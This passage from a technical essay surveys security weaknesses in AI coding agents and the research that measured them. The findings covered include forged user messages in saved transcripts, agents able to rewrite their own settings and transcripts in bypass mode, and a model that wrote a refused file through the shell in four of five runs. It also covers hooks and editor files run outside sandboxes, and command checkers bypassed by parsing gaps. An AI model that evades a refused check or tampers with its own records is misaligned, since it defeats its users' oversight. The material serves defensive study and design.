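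Suppose an agent correctly writes in a note on Monday that the test database is safe to reset. On Wednesday a colleague moves real customer records into that database. On Thursday the model reads the note in a new session and proposes a reset. The note worked somewhat like a script left for a scheduler, and a check on Monday could have found nothing wrong with it.

A note differs from the midnight job in two ways. Cron runs a script as written, while a model may check a note or ignore it. The harness also still checks Thursday's reset, because the agent proposes it as an ordinary action. A note affects which actions the model proposes, whereas a settings file changes which actions it is allowed to take. The gap with notes is therefore mainly one of information, since the user sees a request to reset a database but may not know that it is based on a sentence written three days earlier. If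 the user has approved such commands in advance, nobody reviews the request.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to notes in three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run used a fresh container with no internet access. In scripted runs, a fixed program issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed what the harness would allow regardless of the model's choices. In other runs, a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, made the decisions, and the researchers repeated each test five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container because an agent's own output can be wrong; for example, one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

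In the scripted runs of all three products, text that an agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input in the next session. A note in the user's general memory file appeared in every project. Deleting the file did not remove the text completely, because the session transcript still had a copy.

An agent can load a note without acting on it. In another experiment, the researchers put a false date in a note and gave the agent a task that depended on the date, either renewing a certificate or observing a freeze on changes. The agent did not act on the false date in any of 30 runs, because it checked the computer's clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agent accepted it in all 15 runs.

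The models' behaviour provided the protection here, and the harness did not guarantee it. The protection also depended on the agent being able to check the note. An agent can look up the date, but it cannot easily check a note that the user prefers not to be asked before deletions.

### Saved sessions and scheduled tasks

Agents also save a transcript of each session so that the user can resume it later. The transcript records what the agent did, and the model takes the user's earlier requests from it when the session resumes. Li and colleagues added a forged record to each product's saved transcripts, using that product's own format. Each of the three products loaded the record as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. The products ignored forged records in the wrong format, which shows that they checked a record's format but not its origin. The researchers used the wrong format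 in their first attempt, and would have wrongly concluded that the products were safe if they had stopped there.

A forged user message in the transcript is more serious than a false note, because the model has good reason to follow a message from its user. The forger needs write access to the transcript, which an outsider normally lacks but the agent may have. Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. Gemini CLI's attempt failed, but only because a filter on shell syntax happened to block the command.

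An attacker may be able to get hostile instructions into a saved session without forging anything. When an agent fetched a web page through the shell, the page's content stayed in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs. Any hostile instructions on the page would also remain in the saved session, correctly recorded as tool output.

The products handled permissions better, because a resumed session did not inherit the earlier session's permission mode. If a user had chosen bypass mode before, it would no longer be on. A task scheduled through Claude Code's own scheduling feature did persist, but it did not run within the 200 seconds that the researchers waited. They were using Claude Code without its interactive interface, so this result shows little about whether the task would run in normal use.

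Stopping running tasks was also unreliable. Claude Code's stop function reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running, so a user could believe that a background job had ended while it was still changing files. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no stop function.

### File checks that belong to one tool

The same experiments show why a settings file can be hard to protect. The researchers ran each agent in bypass mode and asked it to write a file outside the workspace. Only Gemini CLI's file tool refused, and it also caught attempts to reach the location through a symbolic link. But a shell command could write the same file in all three products. With the real model in control, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four of them after its file tool had refused. Nobody had told the model to evade a check.

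Similarly, the built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but the shell could reach an internal host in all three products.

These results are partly due to bypass mode, which users choose in order to avoid checks. In both the default mode and the mode that approves edits automatically, Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt prevented the write. Similarly, all three agents could write their own settings files in bypass mode, but only Gemini CLI could do so in the mode that approves edits automatically. Li and colleagues note that they showed only that the files were writable, not that the products adopted the changes, though the Claude Code and Copilot flaws show that products sometimes do adopt them.

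A related weakness affects monitors that use a model to review actions. Codex CLI's reviewer received text the agent had written, including the agent's justification, and saved its verdict in a file the agent could write to. When the researchers simulated failures such as empty replies and dropped connections, Codex CLI and Claude Code both correctly blocked the action. The researchers did not try to trick either reviewer into approving a harmful action.

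### Comparing agents with operating systems

The experiments test part of a larger comparison, in which Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, in areas such as processes, files and identity, and looked for a counterpart to each in today's agents. They found that 11 had carried over with essentially the same meaning and 65 were missing. Another 26 existed in a weakened form, in which protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path bypassed. The remaining 14 worked so differently that the usual reasoning no longer applied. Nine mechanisms, which overlap with these groups, also raised problems new to agents, such as limiting the use of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

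Most of the missing mechanisms are protections. Six of the eight for stored notes and settings are missing, including review before an agent saves a note and limits on which tasks can read it. Only four of the 11 mechanisms that carried over are protections, and all four work at the boundary between the agent and the computer.

The figure of 65 covers only what exists inside the agent. The operating system underneath still has file permissions and can enforce disk quotas. Those controls apply to accounts, not agents, so a gap remains, but the 65 overstates it. The list also includes conveniences such as a debugger, and lacking one matters less than lacking a trustworthy log.

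The evidence for the verdicts also varies. The 13 experiments covered 25 mechanisms. Sixteen results matched the researchers' expectations, seven made a verdict more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to weakened. For 84 mechanisms, the verdict rests on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. They estimate that at least half of the 116 would still be judged missing if those 84 verdicts changed as often as the tested ones did. That estimate is rough, because they chose the 25 for being uncertain and testable rather than at random.

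The researchers used one model and specific product versions. Their runs were non-interactive, so they did not observe people responding to approval prompts. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent. The researchers measured whether boundaries held, so their results do not provide attack success rates.

The study also grades existing defences against Anderson's three requirements:

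| Defence | Always invoked | Tamperproof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools the agent may call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |

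The low rating for rules in the prompt seems right, because they reach the model in the same input as the text they are meant to control. But the high ratings for hooks and sandboxes reflect how they work under good conditions. A hook is tamperproof only if the agent cannot edit the file that defines it, and CVE-2026-25725 let sandboxed code edit that file. Li and colleagues partly accept this, writing that a check outside the model is unavoidable only on the path it covers.

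### Repairs and their costs

Settings are best protected when an administrator owns them, so that neither the agent nor the user's account can change them. Claude Code supports this through managed settings. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* calls managed policy the only layer of control that a user cannot unset. According to the University of Vermont's guidance, a user cannot undo an administrator's rule denying a tool access to a path. The sandbox's file rules, however, merge with the user's own, so the user can widen them unless the administrator also locks them.

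If an administrator makes the sandbox mandatory, Claude Code ignores the project's list of commands that may run outside the sandbox, so a tool that relied on that list may stop working until the administrator adds an exception for it. On a personal computer, the user is usually also the administrator, so the protection depends on running the agent under an ordinary account and never giving it the administrator's password.

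A less demanding repair is to read security settings only from outside the workspace. Claude Code already does this for some settings. Anthropic states that a project's files cannot switch off the sandbox's file limits. Later versions protected more settings. Until version 2.1.285, for example, a project could let the agent retry blocked commands outside the sandbox even if the user had turned that off. The drawback is that a team cannot distribute these settings with its code, so each member has to configure them separately. Moving the settings file also does not help if the agent can write to the new location. Claude Code's sandbox does not restrict the built-in file tools, so the protection must cover those as well as shell commands.

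For saved sessions, Li and colleagues call for a check on what the harness loads and a fresh request for approval of any schedules it restores. A standard technique is for the harness to compute a tag for each record with a secret key. If rᵢ is the i-th record, its tag is

tᵢ = MAC(k, tᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where k is the key, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and MAC is a function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. Each tag depends on the one before, so changing, inserting or removing a record breaks the chain. Cutting records off the end does not, so the harness must also store the latest tag somewhere safe. As with Rel(AI)Build's stamp, the tags are worthless if the agent can read the key, so the key usually has to be kept under a different account.

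Users could no longer edit a transcript by hand, and to move a session to another computer they would have to transfer the key or trust a new one. The tags would also not protect against a hostile web page that the harness had recorded accurately. To guard against that, the harness must still distinguish the user's words from a tool's output when it resumes the session.

Memory needs a different fix, since the agent is supposed to write it. The harness can prompt the user to approve each new note and show where the information came from. This interrupts the user, who may soon approve notes without reading them, and it does not work in unattended sessions. Holding new notes until the user reviews them together causes fewer interruptions, but the agent cannot use them until then. Either way, approval has to cover every write to the memory file, perhaps with help from integrity labels in the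 operating system. If only the file tool requires approval, the agent can write the same note through the shell.

Requiring approval for the note would not have prevented Thursday's database reset, because the note was true when the agent wrote it. An expiry date might have helped, but it would also have made the agent relearn facts that had not changed. Requiring the agent to check that a note is still true before relying on it for a destructive action might also have helped, but the harness would have to enforce this, because a model can overlook an instruction.

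## Project files that editors and Git act on

Settings, notes and transcripts belong to the agent's own harness. A project folder also contains files that the user's other programs act on, and a coding agent can't do much without permission to write in that folder.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a project's code style consistent. The agent writes a script that checks style and sets it as the editor's style checker in the project settings. The editor then runs the script every time the user saves a file. Plenty of projects work this way, but the editor runs the script outside the agent's sandbox, so even without an attacker, a mistake in the script can damage any file the user can change.

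### Files that start programs

VS Code's *Workspace Trust* guide lists several ways that opening or using a folder can run code. Task definitions can start scripts and other programs. Some project settings contain the path of a program, such as a style checker, and most extensions run code of their own. Opening a terminal can also run code, because some shells read files from the current folder. A member of the VS Code team, quoted in Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo based attacks* (2026), said the editor and its extensions run code based on a folder's files to provide features such as completion, compilation and tests.

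Language extensions may run code from a project even when no setting specifies it. A Python extension looks for an interpreter, the program that runs Python code, and may start one that it finds in the project. *Sandboxing*, from the documentation of Zed, another code editor with a built-in agent, gives Rust as an example. A Rust project can define macros that generate code, and the program that analyses Rust source for the editor runs those macros automatically.

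Git runs hooks when the user commits or pushes, and its configuration can name helper programs that it starts during routine operations. This can happen without the user typing a Git command, because editors run Git in the background to show which files have changed. According to Zed, some shell prompts also run it every time they appear.

All three conditions for the gap therefore hold in an ordinary project. The agent can write the file, a host program runs it or acts on its contents, and the host program has the user's full rights.

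### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority because somebody with less authority has told it what to act on. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected statistics about how people used the language. To let the compiler save these, the staff gave it permission to write in its home folder, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

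The style checker follows the same steps:

| Step | Tymshare's compiler | The code editor |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy has authority of its own | It may write in its home folder | It may run programs with the user's full access |
| Somebody with less authority supplies an instruction | A user names the billing file | The agent writes a setting that names its script |
| The deputy acts on the instruction | It asks to open the billing file for writing | It starts the script when the user saves a file |
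| The operating system checks the deputy | The compiler may write there, so the system allows it | The user may run programs, so the system allows it |

The editor has less information than the compiler about where its instruction came from. The compiler received the file name directly from the user who wanted the output, but the editor reads its instruction from a file on disk, and nothing in that file shows whether the user, a colleague or an agent wrote it.

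Hardy didn't blame the code that wrote the debugging output, because it was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. Editor automation has a similar history, since it dates from when people wrote the project files.

Hardy also rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could have refused to write to the billing file, but that file's folder held other sensitive files and would gain more. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to state whether it was using the user's authority or its own, and soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output file, and could not name the billing file as that output without already having the right to change it. In an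 editor built this way, an instruction from the agent would carry only the agent's rights. An ordinary settings file is just text and carries no rights, so existing editors need a substitute.

### Protections that depend on where a folder came from

Git and VS Code already protect users from hostile projects. When somebody clones a repository, copying a project and its history to their own machine, Git does not copy the project's hooks or local configuration, so a stranger can't plant a hook on other people's machines by publishing a project. This protection treats any hook on a machine as the work of somebody who uses that machine, which now includes a local coding agent.

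VS Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) introduced a protection that relies on the user's knowledge. It explained that the editor could not tell whether code was malicious or where it came from, but that the user would know where they had got it. VS Code now opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode and shows a banner that lets the user choose to trust it. Restricted Mode disables or limits tasks, debugging, terminals, project settings and many extensions. This removes the second condition, because the editor largely stops running or acting on the folder's files. Once the user trusts the folder, that decision covers everything in it, including files created later.

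Restricted Mode also disables VS Code's own agents. They can therefore work only in folders the user has already trusted, so Workspace Trust gives no protection against what they write there. It can still help if an agent in a separate program writes to a folder the user has not trusted in VS Code.

The VS Code team member defended this design after attacks that used hostile repositories. He argued that turning off automatic tasks would not protect a user who had trusted a malicious folder. He is probably right, because other features would still run the folder's code. In the style-checker case, however, the user had judged the project's authors correctly before the script arrived.

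*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven ways to cross the security boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe. The paper lists the flaws in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI as fixed. Google accepted both reports on Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch the Antigravity flaws.

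Google's argument is reasonable as a point about urgency. But many developers routinely trust unfamiliar repositories as part of their work, and a careless script can cause harm without an attacker.

### Making sensitive paths read-only

The most direct repair is to prevent the agent from writing the files that host programs act on, which removes the first condition. Codex's read-only Git directory is an example. Codex also protects two folders of agent configuration if they exist, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In some projects, the Git directory is replaced by a small file that points to the real directory elsewhere, and Codex protects both. If a protected path is missing, Codex blocks it with a placeholder, according to OpenAI's *Linux sandbox* notes. Such a placeholder would have prevented the Claude Code flaw.

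Blocking writes to the Git directory also stops the agent from committing its work, because a commit writes there. OpenAI warned in its note on the original change that the command fails by default and Codex has to ask for permission. Zed is stricter, because while its sandbox is on, the user can't allow a command to write to Git's files, even by approving writes everywhere else. The user must commit the work personally or let the agent run a command with no sandbox, which gives the command far more access than a commit needs.

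Cursor protects less of the Git directory. Its *sandbox.json reference* lists only the hooks, the configuration and one attributes file there as always write-protected. The agent can therefore still commit, but it can't change which server the project pushes to, because Git keeps that in its configuration. Cursor also protects the project's VS Code settings, so the user would have had to add the style checker's setting by hand, as they would a debugging setup or a build task.

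Cursor's narrower list interferes less with ordinary work, but it is safe only if Cursor has identified every file in the Git directory that can cause a program to run. Making the whole directory read-only does not require knowing which files those are. Hardy's objection to having the compiler check for particular files applies to any such list, because somebody must extend it whenever a program begins to act on a new file.

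A list can also miss repositories that the agent creates. Zed warns that its agent can create a repository inside the project and control all of that repository's Git files, including configuration that may start a program when the user later runs Git there. A placeholder doesn't work because the agent chooses where the new repository goes. A rule that the operating system applies at each write can cover these repositories. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that the company's sandbox runtime, a separate tool that can sandbox a whole program, uses such a rule on macOS. On Linux, the runtime builds its list once, at startup. That list reliably covers the top level of the project, but it doesn't cover repositories that the session creates afterwards, so Anthropic advises users to review anything a session created during an unattended run.

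Read-only paths cannot protect the project's code, because the agent's job is to change it. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and package managers' hooks as sensitive, because other tools or people may later run those files outside the sandbox. Users can make more paths read-only, such as the development container settings in OpenAI's example, but if they also protected the build scripts, the agent could not fix a broken build.

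### Asking before the agent writes such a file

Requiring approval also addresses the first condition, but less firmly, because the agent can still write the file if somebody agrees. GitHub had described a confirmation for sensitive files as a preview fix for Copilot. It reached ordinary users of VS Code in September 2025, when GitHub (2025) announced that agent mode would ask before changing certain files and that users could choose which ones.

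Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists more than forty names of files and folders for Claude Code, including Git's directory, the settings of two families of editors, shell startup files and the configuration of several package managers. A user's saved rules for allowing edits do not approve writes to these files and folders in advance. An older version of the page states that Claude Code never approves such writes automatically unless the user has turned on bypass mode or made it available in a planning session. In some modes, however, a second model now reviews the writes instead of the user.

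When Claude asks to edit the folder that holds the project's Claude settings, the user may be able to approve edits to the whole folder for the rest of the session. This weakens the check, because a user who chooses this option for a harmless change also approves later changes without seeing them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of remembered decision.

How often approval prompts interrupt ordinary work depends on which files are on the list. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes an agent that also asks before editing the main package file of a JavaScript project and the project files of several other languages. Adding a library often means editing one of these files, so a routine request brings up a prompt. Claude Code's special list leaves out the JavaScript package file, which avoids the interruption. But that file can contain scripts, which Docker notes run during build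 or install steps.

Prompts also lose their value if people stop reading them. Anthropic found that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so this isn't evidence that users let harmful changes through. But it does mean that a user who clicks "yes" without looking will nearly always make the same choice as a careful user, and so will rarely learn to look more closely. When no one is there to answer a prompt, the agent has to stop, skip the change or rely on a model's judgement.

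As with notes, approval that covers only the file tools can miss writes made through the shell. VS Code's own approval for sensitive edits has this limit, according to its guidance on secure development. Approval for the agent's file tools can work alongside read-only paths for its shell commands.

### Running helper programs under the agent's restrictions

A helper that runs in the agent's sandbox can do no more than the agent could. This removes the third condition with respect to rights. It is also the closest of these repairs to Hardy's remedy, because the agent's instruction takes effect with only the agent's authority. The agent could write the style checker and the editor could run it on every save, but a mistake in the script could damage only what the sandbox lets it write, normally the project.

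Products have begun to move in this direction. The local sandboxes for Copilot that GitHub (2026) released as a preview in June isolated only the shell commands that Copilot started, and GitHub described this as a foundation for broader isolation. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* now also deals with local MCP servers and language servers, which are programs that analyse code for an editor. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says that users can configure the sandbox in a Copilot session to cover such servers. In Claude Code, by contrast, language servers, hooks and the command that produces the status line run outside the usual sandbox, according to Anthropic. Users who want all of these inside one boundary have to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is still a research preview.

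These arrangements cover only helpers that belong to the agent's session. The editor's extensions, its Git client and the user's normal terminal usually run outside the sandbox, and Zed says this is true of its product. Sandboxing the whole editor would cover more of these tools, but it would also apply limits designed for an agent to the user's own work.

Even a language server can stop working properly in a sandbox, because it may need to download a library's source, read a cache in the user's home folder or start a compiler from elsewhere on the disk. Git needs credentials to push, and many MCP servers are useful only with network access. Anthropic's runtime blocks all network access until the user lists permitted destinations, so someone has to work out what each helper needs. If they give up and allow everything, the sandbox restricts very little.

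The helper must also stay in the sandbox the next time it runs. Anthropic warns that a session inside the runtime may still have permission to write to Claude Code's configuration files. If the session adds a hook there and the user later starts Claude Code without the runtime, the hook runs with the user's full rights. Anthropic's remedy is to make those files read-only as well.

Users can also turn some helpers off, which removes the second condition. Zed suggests disabling language servers that run code from the project and choosing a shell prompt that does not run programs named by a repository. A Rust programmer who disables such a language server may lose error messages and completion in code that relies on macros, so disabling it suits people reading an unfamiliar project better than people who work on it every day.

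### Recording which files the agent wrote

A provenance label on each file would give the editor the information it lacks in the style-checker example. Cohen and colleagues recommend that products track whether the user, the repository or the agent created a file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk provide some theory for this approach in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They formally define what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks and relate the definition to information-flow integrity, roughly the rule that untrusted data should not influence trusted results.

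A label removes none of the three conditions unless something checks it before the program starts, and then it removes only part of the third. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that records what an agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it, and whether execution followed. A record that a program has run may help an investigator, but it comes too late to stop the program.

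Existing records are also incomplete. VS Code lists the files an agent has changed so that the user can review them, but according to its *Review and revert agent changes* page, the list includes only changes made with supported editing tools, so it omits files the agent wrote through terminal commands. Git can show most other changes to the project but not which program made them, and Docker notes that hooks don't appear in Git's list of differences because they are inside the Git directory. A reliable record would have to come from something that detects every write, such as the sandbox or the operating system.

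Recording which files an agent wrote barely disturbs the user's work, but acting on that record can. An agent that has worked on a project for a month may have changed most of its files. If the editor asked before running anything the agent had written, the user would have to approve the test suite after nearly every task. Labels that mark files as the agent's also become ambiguous when the user corrects two lines of an agent's script, or when a formatting tool rewrites the whole file. The labels may disappear when a colleague clones the project, since Git does not normally store them with a file.

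A narrower rule would require asking the user only when a program the agent wrote is about to start automatically, such as when the user saves a file or opens a folder. Commands the user types would run as usual. The style checker would trigger one question on the first save and another each time the agent changed the script. To avoid missing changes, the editor would also have to check the files the script loads.

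## Command checks that cannot see what a script will do

Asking the user before a script runs is useful only if somebody can tell what the script will do. Anderson wanted a monitor that people could analyse completely. For a per-action check, that means showing that it applies its rules correctly and that the rules catch the actions the policy forbids. Showing that it applies the rules correctly can be easy, since a rule that matches the text of a command may be only a few lines long. Showing that the rules catch forbidden actions is much harder, because policies are mostly about effects, such as deleting files or sending data, and the check examines only the command's text.

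### One command, several effects

Suppose a project contains a script called build.sh. It downloads the current version of a library, compiles the program, and copies the result into a folder named in a settings file. On the first day of each month it also empties a cache of old builds. Nothing in it is harmful. An agent asks to run build.sh, and the user agrees.

On 14 May the settings file names the user's own test folder, and the script puts a new build there. The next day a colleague changes the setting to a folder the whole team uses, and the same command replaces everybody's copy. On 1 June the command also empties the cache, so the next build takes an hour instead of a minute.

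Let Eff(s, σ) be the effect of running command s on a machine in state σ, where the state includes the files, the clock and anything the script downloads. For build.sh,

Eff(s, σ₁) ≠ Eff(s, σ₂)

for many pairs of states, although s never changes. The user approved s without knowing which state it would run in. Recording the script's hash would fix the text of build.sh but not the settings file, the date or the library.

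A check that receives only the command has even less information, because the command gives the script's path and none of its text. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) makes this point about a gate tested on 65 shell scripts. Jing's gate reads the script and resolves its file names from the folder where the script will start, the detail that ruined the cleaning job. Without the gate, 25 of the scripts had effects that the policy forbade, and with it none did. All eight harmless scripts still ran, but eight is too few to show how often the gate would interfere with ordinary work.

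Jing states that the gate does not guess what a construction will run if it cannot list the commands in advance, and that it does not carry values from one statement to the next. The gate therefore could not determine where build.sh will copy its result, because the script reads the folder's name in one line and uses it in another.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more sophisticated checker could follow values through a script, but Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, limits what any checker can determine. The theorem is about what programs do, rather than how their text looks. If some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no checker can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves that way.

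The proof relies on an older result by Alan Turing, that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for whether a script ever deletes a file called old.txt. Take any program P and input w, and write a script S that does two things:

1. It simulates P on input w, without letting P touch any real files.
2. It deletes old.txt.

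S reaches the second step only if the simulation finishes, so

S deletes old.txt ⇔ P stops on w

The perfect checker could then read S and report whether P stops. Turing showed that no program can do this for every P and w, so the perfect checker cannot exist. The argument works equally well if the second step does something other than delete, such as upload a file.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same construction. It shows that anyone can confirm that a script breaks a prohibition by running it until it does, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe script. One example is a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, a question that was still open when the paper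 was written.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply the theorem to agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They prove that no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one without also blocking some that behave differently. A list of approved tools does not avoid the problem if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs from their text, because the danger is then in the interpreter's data. For example, when a user approves Bash, a common Unix shell, and the agent runs build.sh with it, Bash is the approved program and build.sh is the data.

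Real computers have limited memory and time, so in principle these questions do have computable answers. If a script may run for at most T steps, a checker can find the answer by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must itself take roughly T steps, because otherwise a program could run the checker on itself within the time limit and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

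Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a very simple machine, and 1.6 per cent of them were unsafe. Running the longest programs for eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, but running them for 128 steps missed none.

Random programs are a poor model of build scripts, and the theorem is less of an obstacle for build.sh than the information missing from its text. A programmer could read and fully understand the script in a minute, but even better analysis could not determine from the text what the settings file will contain when the script runs, or what the library's publisher will have released by then.

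### What a checker can still do

The theorem rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, but useful checks are still possible. A checker can refuse every program it cannot prove safe, even though some of those programs are safe. The Linux verifier does this for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the kernel. A checker can also accept only programs written in a restricted language that makes it easy to determine whether they are safe.

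The other option is to watch the program run and stop it when it attempts something forbidden. Nobody has to predict what it will do, because the date and the settings file are known by then. A sandbox works this way, and *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) goes further by running each command on a copy before deciding whether to allow it. But the agent's monitor has to be present when the program runs, and it isn't when cron starts a script at midnight.

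### Matching the text of a command

Many agents use simpler checks that compare a command with lists or patterns. A list of forbidden commands needs constant additions because many commands can do the same thing. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) studied 1,709 such lists and found that those with gaps would need an average of 217 more commands each to block specific operations.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a more careful matcher, which their company sells. It sorts commands into 33 classes by their likely consequences, such as reading credentials or running code from the internet. If a command fits several classes, the matcher chooses the most severe. It does not use a language model to classify commands, and within a release it always gives the same command the same class.

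They tested it on skills, which are folders of instructions that show an agent how to do a task. Public registries scan skills for malicious content, but a skill without any can still instruct an agent to do something that its user's employer forbids. Taneja and Weber found 705 skills that every scanner had rated clean but contained such an instruction, usually to download code and run it. One publisher accounted for 506 of them. When a live agent followed 53 skills of this kind, it attempted a forbidden action in 23 cases, and the matcher stopped all 23.

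Taneja and Weber concede that their product falls short on two of Anderson's requirements. It is only partly tamperproof, because an agent with a shell can edit the configuration that installs it. It is also only partly verifiable, because it matches a command's surface text and an adversary can find a wording it misses. Outsiders can run the product but cannot read its patterns, which makes verification harder.

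Taneja and Weber measured the second weakness with 59 commands that they had rewritten without changing their effect. The matcher recognised 75 per cent of them, or 52 per cent if each rewriting technique counts equally. It missed all three cases that separated downloading a program from running it, because neither step is dangerous alone and the matcher checks each command separately. Taneja and Weber accept that better patterns will not solve this. The matcher would need to parse the shell's grammar and keep a record of earlier commands.

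A record of harmless runs is also weak evidence. If a command has run N times without a failure, the highest failure rate ε that the record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent, and lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 clean runs. Taneja and Weber note that their own product uses ten by default. They also warn that the formula assumes the runs are independent, which an agent's repeated actions are not. Twenty clean runs of build.sh in mid-May provide no evidence about what it will do on 1 June.

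### Two readings of the same command

A check can misjudge a command even when no script is involved. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight production coding agents, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. In all eight, a checker parses the text of a command and decides whether to allow it. The agent then passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. If the two parses differ, the shell runs something other than what the checker approved.

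Li counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass such checks. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream agents and 113 concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was not among the eight tested.

The test framework, also called ParseGap, gives each command to a vendor's unmodified checker and separately runs it with Bash in a container without network access. It records which programs start and which files change. ParseGap reports a violation if the checker allows a command whose observed effects break the policy. Commands that have no forbidden effect when run do not count, so failed attacks cannot make a checker look better than it is.

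Li traced the violations to 17 root causes, of which 15 were faults and two were permissive default settings for unattended use. Most arose at one of three points:

- **Parsing.** The checker and the shell divide the text into commands differently. A fault in a shared parsing library hid a second command from the checkers in Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI.
- **A utility's arguments.** The checker and the shell agree on the commands, but the checker does not know what a program's arguments can do. Some programs that people use to inspect files can also write files or start other programs. Every checker allowed some cases of this kind, ranging from 9 to 47 out of 55.
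- **Confinement.** In Codex CLI, a rule allowing a command also switched off the read-only sandbox for that command. This affected 39 of the same 55 cases, although the sandbox alone prevented lasting file changes in all 55.

The Codex result is the most troubling, because a user who added rules for read commands that seemed harmless lost a working protection. Li reported the newly found faults to the vendors in November 2026 and withheld the inputs that trigger the unfixed ones.

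The next table compares the checkers under a read-only policy. The second column counts harmful cases involving a utility's arguments. The other two columns use a separate collection of ordinary commands, some of which do more than read.

| Checker | Harmful cases allowed (of 55) | Read-only commands held back (of 161) | Other commands allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 47 | 3 | 53 |
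| Cline | 44 | 0 | 219 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 6 | 39 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 4 | 48 |
| Codex CLI | 39 | 37 | 2 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 28 | 2 |
| Continue | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| ShellPlan (Li's repair) | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Cline's figures for ordinary commands are not strictly comparable with the other vendors' figures, because its standard check could not express the same policy. Among the other checkers, those that held back the fewest read-only commands allowed the most harmful cases.

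Li also ran the complete products with two frontier models in control. Commands with forbidden effects succeeded in all 16 pairings of agent and model. In 14 pairings, the user had configured restrictions. The other two involved Continue, which allows shell commands by default when nobody is present to approve them. In most trials, Li asked the model directly to run the test command, so the results show that the faults occur in real products but not how often an agent would run into them.

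### How ShellPlan works

A command checker usually interprets the command text, decides whether to allow it based on that interpretation, and then passes the original text to a shell, which interprets it again. ShellPlan instead turns the text into a plan once, checks that plan, and executes it.

It first compiles the command into a typed plan, a tree that specifies which programs will run, in what order, with which arguments, and where their input and output will go. The compiler accepts only a strict subset of Bash and refers anything else to the user.

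ShellPlan then checks every command in the plan. Its positive specifications for 20 common utilities list the options and number of arguments it accepts. An unlisted option fails the check even if nobody has ever used it in an attack, whereas a list of forbidden options would let it through. An earlier prototype without these specifications allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases. Before running Git, ShellPlan inspects the repository's configuration and proceeds only if every setting is on an approved list. This excludes the hooks and helper programs that a project can use to make Git run code.

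Finally, ShellPlan executes the plan. Some arguments, such as the files that match a pattern, become known only at this stage, so ShellPlan fills them in and checks the arguments again. It then starts each program directly through the operating system, without a shell. It never loosens the sandbox, so an approval cannot remove that protection the way it did in Codex.

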